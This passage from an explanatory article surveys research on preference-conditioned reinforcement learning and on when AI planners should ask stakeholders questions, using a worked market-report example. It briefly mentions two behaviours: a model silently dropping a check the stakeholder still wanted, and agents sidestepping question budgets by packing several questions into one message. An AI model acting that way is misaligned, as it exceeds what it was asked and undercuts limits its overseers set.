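4. The agent stores what happened in a memory called a replay buffer, and the training procedure draws past experiences from it to improve the predictions.

For each experience, training moves the predicted vector towards a target:

y(w) = r + γ Q(s′, a*; w)

Here r is the vector of rewards the agent just received, s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest weighted total there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The method computes this target twice, once with the current weights and once with weights chosen at random from those the agent has met before. The error it tries to reduce is the average of the two:

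½ |y(w_now) − Q(s, a; w_now)| + ½ |y(w_past) − Q(s, a; w_past)|

Suppose an agent working on the market report has spent a day analysing the survey, with rewards of −0.1 for speed, −0.1 for cost and +0.2 for quality. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores discounting.) Next it could run more interviews, with predicted Q-values of −0.4, −0.2 and +0.5 in the same order, or write up the results, with −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. For simplicity, assume the network makes these predictions under both sets of weights below. Under the current weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, writing up scores higher (−0.06 against −0.18), so adding its Q-values to the day's rewards gives a training target of −0.2, −0.2 and +0.3. Under the earlier weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, more interviews score higher (0.18 against 0.02), and the target is −0.5, −0.3 and +0.7. The same day of experience therefore improves the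 network's predictions both for a stakeholder who prioritises speed and for one who prioritises quality. Training on past weights also helps to stop the network forgetting how to act under them.

Abels and colleagues added a second memory that keeps whole episodes with varied results, because a normal replay buffer fills up with experience gathered under recent weights. They tested the methods in Minecart, a simulated game in which the agent drives a cart from a base to five mines, digs up two kinds of ore and returns to sell them. The objectives are the amounts of each ore and the fuel used, and the weights act as prices. Any of seven policies can be optimal, depending on the weights.

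The weights jumped to random new values every 50,000 steps in one test and drifted continually in the other, taking ten episodes to reach each new target. The table shows average regret per episode, which is how far the agent fell short of the best possible result. All three methods used the second memory.

| Method | Jumps, whole run | Jumps, last 250,000 steps | Drift, whole run | Drift, last 250,000 steps |
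|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained only on the current weights | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.430 | 0.319 |
| A library of networks, one per stored policy | 0.191 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| Conditioned network | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.219 | 0.064 |

The library eventually did as well as the conditioned network when the weights stayed fixed for long periods, but when they drifted, it did worse than a single network that was not given the weights. No network in the library had enough time to learn accurate values, so the method kept old policies that it had overestimated and discarded better new ones. Any planner that stores plans with estimated scores may likewise choose a plan because its score is too high.

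Training on past weights mattered most when changes were rare. With neither this training nor the second memory, the conditioned network had a regret of 0.347 under jumping weights, slightly worse than the 0.324 of a single network with an ordinary memory. Under drifting weights, omitting past weights from training made almost no difference.

### Policies that do not follow their weights

Researchers have since built many weight-conditioned policies, and some now run on real robots. Training with varied preferences seems important. In *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management*, Heo and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained with changing preferences handled a range of preferences significantly better than agents trained with static ones. But a policy that accepts weights as an input may not follow them, and the usual metrics can fail to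 reveal this.

One of these metrics, expected utility, takes the set of results a policy produced, picks the best result for each set of weights, and averages the totals. A planner could deliver Thorough whenever the stakeholder asks for speed and Fast whenever the stakeholder asks for quality. Its set of results contains both reports, so its expected utility over those two requests is the average of 0.68 and 0.67, or 0.675, the same as a perfect planner's. But the reports the stakeholder receives are worth 0.37 and 0.48, an average of 0.425. Hypervolume, another common metric, measures how much of the space of possible results the set matches or beats. It cannot detect this mismatch either, because it also ignores which request led to which result.

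*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (May 2026) demonstrates the problem in three games by comparing a weight-conditioned agent with two agents that cannot see the weights. In Snake, one of these two had a higher hypervolume than the conditioned agent (1.17 to 1.02) and a slightly higher expected utility. The paper proposes checking each objective separately, using the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the result on it. A value of 1 means that more weight always brings a better result, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that more weight always brings a worse result.

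In Tetris, the conditioned agent's correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87 on all three objectives. In Snake, they were 0.96 for the death objective, −0.16 for food and −0.66 for "corpse", so putting more weight on "corpse" tended to reduce the agent's score on it. The researchers suspect a fault in the reward design. A planner with this problem might deliver a worse report when the stakeholder asked for more quality.

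The researchers also change the agent's weights midway through a 1,000-step game of Tetris. For the first 500 steps, the weights are split equally between dropping pieces quickly and making combinations, with none on rotating pieces. Then all the weight moves to rotation. Without any retraining, the agent starts rotating pieces much more often after a short delay, which the researchers attribute to a memory layer in the network.

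This is close to the market report's change of priorities, and it's encouraging because training of this kind typically keeps the weights fixed throughout an episode. But the example comes from a single game, Tetris, chosen because the change is easy to see. Tetris was also the game in which the agent followed its weights most consistently. Switching is easier there because the agent can start rotating pieces at any moment, while a report that is already late on day eight can no longer be delivered early.

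Flexibility can also reduce performance somewhat. In most of the games, an ordinary agent trained for one fixed combination of objectives outperformed the conditioned agent, although over a narrower range. A planner whose stakeholder rarely changes priorities may not need to give up performance for flexibility.

### How reusing experience can narrow a policy

A policy that must serve every set of weights needs a lot of experience, which makes reusing episodes appealing. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, reuses episodes by relabeling them. After an episode, the method treats the trade-off the agent achieved as if someone had requested it. The idea comes from training robots to reach target locations, where a robot that misses its target can still learn how to reach the place where it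 ended up.

The analogy is weaker for preferences. Suppose the weights on speed, cost and quality are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the planner produces a botched report that scores 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing these scores by their sum gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so relabeling records the episode as work for someone who mainly wanted speed. That person would value the botched report at 0.22 and Fast, which was also available, at 0.68.

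Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested relabeling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, mostly walking and hopping robots. Relabeling harmed performance in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, helped in one and made no clear difference in 16. It did harm mainly by narrowing the range of preferences the agents trained on. A hopping robot that keeps falling over early achieves much the same trade-off every time, so relabeling turns many different requested preferences into nearly the same one. In the harmed combinations, the agents fell more than 10% short of the unrelabeled baseline on an average of 69% of possible preferences, a share that Bonin and colleagues call the abandoned preference mass.

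To repair this, they mix the two sets of weights, taking 75% from the request and 25% from the result. In the example, the planner would record the botched report under weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Mixing reduced the abandoned share from 69% to 6% and restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations, but it harmed one combination where plain relabeling had made no difference. Abels and colleagues also reuse each experience for a second set of weights, but they draw that set from requests the agent has received, which should avoid this kind of narrowing.

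Bonin and colleagues also found a fault in the usual relabeling formula, which replaces negative scores with zero. If spending counts as a negative reward, the relabeled weight on cost is always zero. The team corrected the fault before running the main tests, so it does not explain the 19 failures. Those tests used only two or three objectives, and nobody has yet shown whether the narrowing gets worse with more.

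### Limiting how fast the weights move

With a short list of plans, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the choice. With the cost weight at 0.2, for example, Fast scores higher than Thorough once the speed weight passes about 0.35. A planner that estimates the weights from a stakeholder's messages could therefore switch back and forth between plans because of noise in its estimates.

*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in a four-legged robot that carries loose boxes on its back over slopes and steps. The robot has two objectives, moving well and keeping the boxes steady. As it walks, a second network, the weight adjuster, sets the weights rather than a person, using sensor readings of the robot's posture and movement. In a run over a 44% slope,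 the adjuster put about 0.95 of the weight on the boxes while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 as the robot set off on flat ground, 0.8 during the climb and 0.9 on the way down.

The adjuster changes the weights at most once every 0.08 seconds, while the robot controls its legs four times as often. During training, it also pays a penalty for abrupt changes:

penalty = λ × (sum of the squared changes in the weights)

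Moving 0.35 of the weight from the boxes to movement in one step gives a penalty of 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245, before multiplying by λ. Making the same move in five equal steps gives a fifth of that penalty in total. The multiplier λ ranges from 0.5 when the robot is stable to 0.02 when its posture or instructions change quickly, so the adjuster learns to shift the weights gradually in stable conditions and quickly when needed.

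In 80 trials on the real robot, the method succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained with fixed reward weights. But in simulation, the adjuster succeeded 69.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% when the best fixed preference for each terrain and load was chosen after seeing the results. Adjusting the weights during the task was useful mainly because nobody had to know the right ones in advance. Namura and colleagues did not test the adjuster without the penalty, so it's unclear how much the smoothing contributed.

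A planner could smooth its estimates by moving only a quarter of the way towards each new one. If its estimate of the speed weight starts at 0.32 and alternates between 0.37 and 0.32, the smoothed weight stays below 0.35 and the planner keeps Thorough. Smoothing also delays the planner's response to a real change. If the speed weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the smoothed weight goes to 0.3 and then 0.375, so the planner prefers Fast only after the second update. This delay makes sense for weights the planner has guessed, but when the stakeholder states new weights outright, smoothing only makes the planner slower to follow them.

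Another approach is to change the formula that combines the objectives. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) prove in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that, with a suitable nonlinear formula, each preference has exactly one best result, and a small change in preference changes that result only slightly. Their proof relies on policies that can blend behaviours, so a planner that has to pick one of four reports will still switch abruptly from one to another.

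### What carries over to planners built on language models

Developers usually steer a language-model planner at run time, with instructions or a rubric, rather than training it on numerical priority weights. Weight-conditioned training suits problems that a simulator can repeat hundreds of thousands of times and score automatically. It suits a market report less well, because each report takes a week and the company may never order another like it.

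Training can prepare a policy for new priorities when the decisions are small and frequent. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a router that receives a prompt and weights for quality and cost, then picks which language model should answer. Its reward is the quality weight times the answer's quality, minus the cost weight times the normalized cost. For example, a strong model might have quality 0.9 and cost 0.8, and a cheap one quality 0.7 and cost 0.2. The strong model scores higher, 0.56 to 0.52, when the weights are 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for cost, but equal weights favor the cheap one, 0.25 to 0.05. A planner could assign routine tasks to AI workers this way, but the router treats each prompt as a separate decision, so it doesn't learn how to rearrange a half-finished project.

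The alternative is to put the weights in the prompt, but then the planner depends on how closely the model follows them. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested this in emergency triage by telling models how much worse it was to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily, then working out from 1,248 case variants what ratio the models had applied. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude models moved in the right direction, but usually not far enough. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off barely responded to large changes in the prompt.

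A model may also change things nobody asked it to. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measured this in rewritten text, using features such as reading level and length, and found such side effects even in strong models. Reinforcement learning reduced the errors but did not remove the side effects. So a planner told to "get this out sooner" might also drop the check on the revenue figures, even though the stakeholder still wants it.

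The coverage set probably carries over best because it needs no training. A language model can draft several plans and estimate their scores. Ordinary code can then discard the plans that wouldn't be best under any weights and use the current weights to choose among the rest. The choice still depends on the model's estimates and on whether its drafts include a good plan, but not on how the model interprets "speed 0.6".

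### Ordering the work to keep options open

A coverage set also shows which work is safe to do first. Any task that appears in every plan in the set will be useful whatever the weights turn out to be. For the market report, Fast, Cheap and Thorough all need clean survey data and headline figures, which take a day. Only Thorough needs the second round of interviews, which costs $5,000 that the planner cannot get back.

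If one analyst does everything, the planner should schedule the shared day before the interviews. The total time is the same in either order, but with the shared day first, a change of priorities that day would waste nothing.

If a second worker is free to run the interviews, starting them at once would finish Thorough a day sooner than waiting. On scales of 1 to 10 days and $5,000 to $20,000, with starting weights of 0.2 each for speed and cost, a day is worth 0.2 ÷ 9, or about 0.022, and $5,000 is worth 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.067. The possible loss is three times the possible gain, so the planner should book the interviews immediately only if it estimates the chance of switching away from Thorough during that first day at below 25%. Waiting protects only against changes that arrive during the wait, so if the stakeholder changes priorities on day four, the $5,000 is lost whether or not the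 planner waited.

The planner can limit its potential losses by booking the interviews in smaller batches, or by paying a little more for a booking it can cancel. It should also make sure workers don't do the shared tasks too thoroughly at first. Cleaning the survey data to the standard that Thorough requires could take longer than the whole of Fast, so workers should start with only the cleaning that every plan needs and leave the rest until the planner commits to Thorough.

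## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

A planner with good plans ready for many priorities still needs the current priorities to choose among them. The stakeholder can usually say what the priorities are, but answering each question takes time. The value of information is the expected improvement in the planner's results from getting an answer before it acts. A question is worth asking if this value outweighs the time the stakeholder spends answering.

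Suppose the market report's stakeholder has sent a slightly impatient message. The planner now believes with probability 0.7 that the old weights hold (0.2 for speed, 0.2 for cost and 0.6 for quality) and with probability 0.3 that the new ones do (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2). Where the 0.3 might come from is a separate problem, and this calculation ignores switching costs. If the planner acts now, it can expect these totals:

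Thorough: 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.58

Fast: 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.54

Cheap and Balanced both come to about 0.47, so the planner would continue with Thorough. If it asks first and gets a true answer, it can choose Thorough under the old weights and Fast under the new ones:

0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.673

The answer is worth 0.673 − 0.58 = 0.093, so the planner should ask if the question costs less than that. In general, the value of asking question q is

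VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(after y) − V(now)

where the sum covers every possible answer y, P(y) is the probability of that answer, and V is the expected total of the best plan given what the planner knows at that point.

An answer is valuable only if it would change the plan. Here there is a 30% chance that the answer would move the planner from Thorough to Fast, a gain of 0.31, so the expected value of the answer is 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.093. This value peaks at about 0.118, when the probability of the new weights is 0.38 and the two plans have equal expected value. Above that probability, the planner would switch to Fast without asking, so the answer would help only if it showed that switching was a mistake.

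A question has no value for planning if no answer could change the plan. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states this condition formally, with two qualifications. An answer can also change what an agent is allowed to do, and asking may have a social effect, such as showing courtesy.

Real answers are less reliable than this example assumes, partly because people work out their preferences while answering. If the stakeholder answers correctly 90% of the time, whichever weights are true, the question is worth 0.070. At 70% it is worth 0.025. Below about 59% it is worth nothing, because the planner would stay with Thorough even if the stakeholder said that speed now comes first.

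### What the calculation leaves out

Cutting the cost of a report from $20,000 to $5,000 is worth 0.2 under both sets of weights, so 0.093 is worth about $7,000. Ten minutes of a manager's time at $150 an hour costs $25. On those figures, the planner should ask even if it estimates the chance of a change at one in five hundred. By the same reasoning, it could justify asking again after every message, which no stakeholder would tolerate. The hourly rate leaves out the manager's broken concentration and annoyance at answering the same question twice, which are much harder to price than the plans.

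The idea is older than computer planners. Raiffa and Schlaifer used it in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) to work out whether a statistical sample would be worth its cost. Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) argued that how much a piece of information matters depends on the consequences of the decision as well as on probabilities.

Some recent work on AI agents still measures information by probabilities alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to ask questions that make the user's true goal look more probable. The model raised the success rate of five customer-service agents by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task. That measure probably works well when most details of a request affect whether the task succeeds, but it could mislead the market report's planner.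 If the planner has no idea whether the stakeholder prefers blue charts or green ones, asking would resolve 1 bit of uncertainty, more than the 0.88 bits resolved by asking about priorities, even though the choice of plan doesn't depend on the charts' colour.

### Early systems for asking about preferences

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that chooses which questions to ask about a person's preferences. It starts with a probability distribution over what a new person might want, which it can learn from similar people. At each step it asks the question with the highest value of information and updates the distribution. It stops when the expected loss from acting on the current distribution falls below a set threshold. For the market report, that expected loss is 0.093, the same as the value of a perfect answer.

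They tested the program on preferences recorded from 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal tests, in a decision model with 108 possible outcomes. With the looser of two thresholds, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, although the worst case took 16. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stricter threshold needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions. These results suggest that a planner can often make a good decision while knowing little about the stakeholder's preferences. However, the answers came from recorded preferences, so the test didn't account for people getting tired of answering questions.

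This program evaluates one question at a time, so it can stop asking too soon. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out that some questions are useful only in combination. Suppose Fast is the right plan only if the board meeting has moved forward and the board would also accept a shorter report. The planner treats these conditions as independent and gives each a probability of 0.3. A yes to either question raises the probability of the new weights from 0.09 to 0.3, still below the 0.38 at which it would switch. Each question alone is therefore worth nothing, and a planner that looks only one question ahead would ask neither, even though the pair is worth 0.09 × 0.31, or about 0.028.

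Boutilier's solution treats the whole conversation as one decision problem, in which questions have costs and answers may be wrong. It is much harder to compute and assumes that the person's preferences never change. Chajewska and colleagues had suggested extending their own approach to preferences that change over time, but warned that this would be more controversial philosophically.

### Letting a language model do the calculation

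The early systems needed someone to specify the possible preferences and the form of the questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, a paper from January 2026, have a language model supply most of the numbers instead. The method works like this:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It calculates the expected value of the best available action under those probabilities.
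3. It considers a small set of candidate questions, all multiple-choice or yes-no.
4. For each question, it predicts how a user with each possible intent would answer. Weighting those predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
5. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation, estimates the probabilities again and finds the best action.
6. It averages the values of those best actions, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of a question. The result is the question's net value.
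7. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, then repeats the process with the real answer. When no question has a positive net value, or it reaches a maximum number of questions, it acts.

Suppose the market report's planner considers two questions and deducts 0.02 from the value of asking each. Asking whether speed now matters more than depth has a net value of 0.093 − 0.02 = 0.073. Asking whether cost matters as much as before would get the same answer under both sets of weights, so its net value is −0.02. The planner asks about speed. If it treats the answer as certain, no other question has a value of 0.02 or more, so it stops asking.

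Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, worth 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, worth 10 points
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose, based on five earlier choices
- buying a product online from a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt"

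The researchers compared the value-of-information method with four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is worthwhile because it ignores the stakes. A planner can be 70% sure of the old weights whether the wrong plan would lose 0.31 or 0.01. The value-of-information method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. This is an advantage for a planner, which can rarely repeat a job to try different thresholds.

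But the method did worst when the penalty for asking a question was high. In one series of tests that combined the animal and disease tasks, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05 per question. At a penalty of 0.10 it trailed by 0.90 points, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities it should have done at least as well, on average, as asking nothing, because it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

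The method's main weakness is that the same model estimates what the user wants, how the user will reply and what the reply implies, and nothing outside the model corrects these estimates. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. A planner can also fail to ask when it should. If it gives the new weights a probability of 0.05 when 0.3 would be right, it values the answer at 0.016, below the 0.02 needed to justify asking, so it doesn't ask. Not asking then loses 0.073 on average. The tests also used ready-made questions and actions, while a project planner has to write its own.

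### Question budgets and attention cost

A simpler approach is to limit the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, October 2026) tested limits of one to three questions per task, called interruption budgets. Exchanges that the rules require, such as checking a customer's identity, do not count toward the limit. Once an agent uses up its budget, the system refuses further questions and tells the agent to proceed with what it knows.

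Zhang and colleagues also measure how much attention the questions take:

attention cost = sum over all questions of [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Here r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how worthwhile it is, from 0 to 10. A language model gives both scores without seeing the user's reply. A question is worthwhile if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent cannot find it in the conversation or with its tools. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units, and the worst possible question costs 3.

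To check the formula, two annotators compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they rated the conversation with the higher attention cost as more tiring in 75% of their judgments. Nearly all of this agreement came from the value score, which alone matched 73.6% of the judgments. Pointless questions seem to annoy people more than badly phrased ones, though the annotators were reading transcripts, not being interrupted during their own work.

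The main experiment covered eight language models in four customer-service settings, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Compared with unlimited questions, the budgets had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of reward (0–100 scale) | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
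| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total reward, but this overstates how well the budgets worked, because agents that asked nothing already earned about 35 points, against 49.4 with unlimited questions. The last column is a fairer measure of what the agents lost by having a budget. In a separate research task, where users held many more clues, budgets reduced attention cost by only 15.6%, and the agents lost 3.1 points.

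The right budget also depends on the model. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. When Zhang and colleagues valued each unit of attention at three points of reward, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. An agent can also get around a limit on messages by putting several questions into one message, and the average message already contained about two.

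Reviewing each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers saved another 13% of attention cost with little loss of reward. A planner should be careful about copying this, because the review blocks questions the user has already answered, and the attention-cost formula assigns them a higher cost. If the stakeholder put quality first on Monday, asking again on Thursday would look wasteful, although it may be the only way to learn that speed now matters more. The planner therefore needs to check whether it has an earlier answer and, if so, judge whether that answer is likely to be out of date.

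### Why the adapted method failed

Zhang and colleagues also tested a gate based on Dong and colleagues' method. In customer service it did not save any attention. Its cost was 30.7 on their rescaled measure, compared with 29.5 for agents that could ask freely, and its reward was 2 points lower. The gate differs from the original in ways that explain much of this result:

| | Dong and colleagues' method | Zhang and colleagues' gate |
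|---|---|---|
| What the answer should improve | The expected value of the final action | The probability of the most likely interpretation |
| Minimum improvement | The cost of the question | A fixed 0.2686 |
| Requests it reviews | Every question | Clarifications, but not confirmations or suggestions |
| When a question fails the test | The agent acts without asking | The agent revises it, and may send it anyway after two failed revisions |

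In the market report, a true answer about priorities would raise the highest probability from 0.7 to 1. The gate would allow the question because of this 0.3 improvement, even if all four plans were equally good. If the planner were 75% sure of the old weights, the improvement would be 0.25 and the gate would reject the question, however much depended on the answer. The gate ignores how much the answer would improve the choice of plan, which is what distinguishes value of information from confidence.

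The gate was also too permissive. In a sample of its reviews, 82% of the best questions passed the threshold and only 18% of reviews ended in rejection. Among the questions it approved, its estimates of their value did not correlate with the judge's.

Zhang and colleagues later closed the leaks and gave the gated agents the same budgets as ordinary agents. The gated agents then asked about as many questions as the ordinary ones, but their questions scored 8.8 points lower for value on a 100-point scale, and they earned 4.6 points less reward for the same demand on attention. So the leaks were not the only problem. The researchers say their findings concern their version of the method, not the original in its original setting. The results add to doubts about probabilities that a language model estimates for itself, but they do not refute value of information as a rule for asking. A budget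 needs no such estimates, so a planner could use one as a safeguard against too many questions and use the value calculation to choose which ones to ask.

### How questions affect the people who answer them

In the formula, a true answer can never make the planner's decision worse, because the planner can ignore it. But a question also affects the stakeholder, who still has to check the work. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) tested this in an experiment with 180 people.

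Each participant used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed their answers. Two of the three recommendations each participant received broke a requirement stated in the instructions. For example, the assistant recommended a lock that a participant could install without help, as they wanted, but it would arrive in two weeks and the deadline was one week.

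| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was a benefit, since people who had stated their preferences asked for fewer changes based on taste. But they were also more likely to accept a recommendation that broke a stated requirement. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They apparently regarded the parts they had been asked about as settled. Their ratings of trust in the assistant did not change significantly, so asking people whether they trust a planner may not reveal the problem.

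The experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer, and none of the participants had to live with their choices. Even so, a planner could subtract the effect from a question's value. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of its plans break one of the stakeholder's limits, and that each such mistake loses 0.5 if nobody catches it. Raising the chance that a mistake is missed by 13 percentage points would then lose an average of 0.2 × 0.13 × 0.5, or 0.013, per plan. Subtracting this leaves most of the 0.093 in the running example, but it would make a question worth only 0.01 harmful.

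Zheng and colleagues suggest that AI systems run extra checks on whatever they have just asked about. For the market report, a planner that has asked about speed should itself check that the new plan still meets the budget and the deadline. It could also list those limits beside the plan to prompt the stakeholder to look at them again.

### Wording a question about priorities

People who cannot describe their preferences in general can often choose between examples. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) give the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar city who doesn't know what kind of tourist she is, but can say which of two places she would rather visit. In their mathematical model, a question is worth more when its answer helps to predict other preferences. For instance, a stakeholder who gives up depth for speed might also accept plainer charts. Such guesses work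 less well for people with unusual preferences, so they benefit more from extra questions.

The market report's planner could ask for the new weights directly, or it could ask, "Would you rather have a short report on day 2 or the full analysis on day 8? Either would cost about $15,500." (The dates and price follow from the scores of Fast and Thorough on scales of 1 to 10 days and $5,000 to $20,000.) The second question is easier to answer because the stakeholder doesn't need to know what "speed 0.6" means or how long the scale is. It also shows what the stakeholder would give up with each option. Zheng and colleagues wrote similar questions, with two options that each had a benefit and a downside. Participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

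The planner should pick options that are clearly different. Chajewska and colleagues note that people's answers are least reliable when they are almost indifferent. Fast and Thorough differ by 0.19 under the old weights and 0.31 under the new ones, so the stakeholder should find the choice fairly easy. Cheap and Balanced tie under the old weights and differ by only 0.02 under the new ones, so choosing between them would be harder and the answer would be almost useless.

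The planner learns less from a choice between two plans than from a full set of weights. A stakeholder with weights of 0.3 for speed, 0.6 for cost and 0.1 for quality would pick Fast over Thorough, but would get 0.67 from Cheap and only 0.49 from Fast. If the planner suspects that cost has become more important too, it should offer Cheap as a third option. It should also invite the stakeholder to say "neither" and explain why, because the reason might be a fixed deadline or an unmentioned objective, which the planner couldn't learn from a choice between two plans.

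Asking a person for weights is more useful when the available plans keep changing, because the planner can apply the weights to plans that did not exist when it asked. Asking the person to choose between plans only narrows the range of possible weights, which may not be enough to settle the next decision. For an urgent decision between known plans, asking for a choice is probably better. If the planner has to compare the answer with priorities recorded at the start, it should use the same form of question as before.

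## Deciding when to ask, and what to do while waiting

A question worth asking today may not be worth asking next week. Asking the market report's stakeholder about priorities was worth 0.093, but that figure assumed the planner could drop Thorough for Fast without losing anything. In practice there is a switching cost, meaning the discarded work and the disruption to workers. If leaving Thorough costs 0.2, the question is worth much less:

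0.3 × (0.31 − 0.2) = 0.033

Once the switching cost reaches 0.31, the planner would finish Thorough whatever the stakeholder said, so the question is worth nothing.

Switching costs usually grow as work proceeds, and can rise suddenly. On the scales used earlier, booking $5,000 of interviews adds 0.067 to the cost of leaving Thorough and lowers the value of the question by 0.02. The planner should therefore ask before it makes such commitments, rather than at fixed times. Later in the job, it also needs a higher probability that priorities have changed to justify asking. If asking costs 0.02, a 7% chance is enough when switching is free, but the chance has to be above 18% when the switching cost is 0.2.

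A question can also come too early. A stakeholder who will change their mind on day four will give the old answer on day one. The best time to ask whether priorities have changed is when there is some reason to suspect it, but before the next expensive step.

### Experiments on the timing of answers

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a job. They took 84 task variants with a piece of information removed from the instructions, and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions that the same model needed when it had full instructions. The missing piece was one of four kinds:

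- the goal, such as which file format the user wants
- an input, such as where the data is
- a constraint, such as a date range
- context, meaning background knowledge

The agents could not ask questions, so they got the missing information only when the researchers sent it. For comparison, agents also attempted each task with full instructions, and separately with the information missing throughout. Four models completed over 6,000 runs in total, and three of them attempted all the tasks. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools in short tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

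| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
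| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start, while learning it at 70% was no better than never learning it. In one task, the user wanted a spreadsheet, but the models assumed a different format. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions and start again, and by 90% all of them had finished the job in the wrong format. Information about the inputs lost its value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point. Agents that don't know where the data is tend to look for it, and some of what they find is useful.

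A planner that has missed the best moment to ask should not conclude that it is too late. In the paper's SWE-Bench Pro results, late information about goals, constraints or inputs beat no information, even when it arrived 90% of the way through the task. Only the input results for MCP-Atlas show clear harm, and they cover just 28 combinations of model and task. These findings don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification of any kind after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none at all.

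However, the late gains may be smaller than they look. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks took only one action with full instructions, so the "90%" message arrived at the same moment as the "10%" one. When Gulati and colleagues tested each kind of missing information, they found no statistically significant benefit after the 30% point.

They also estimated how much early work was wasted, by counting the actions that did not appear in runs with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office tasks, this share rose from 0% when the information came at 10% to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These are upper limits, because some of the extra actions were useful exploration, but they give a rough measure of how much more work is wasted when a change of direction comes later.

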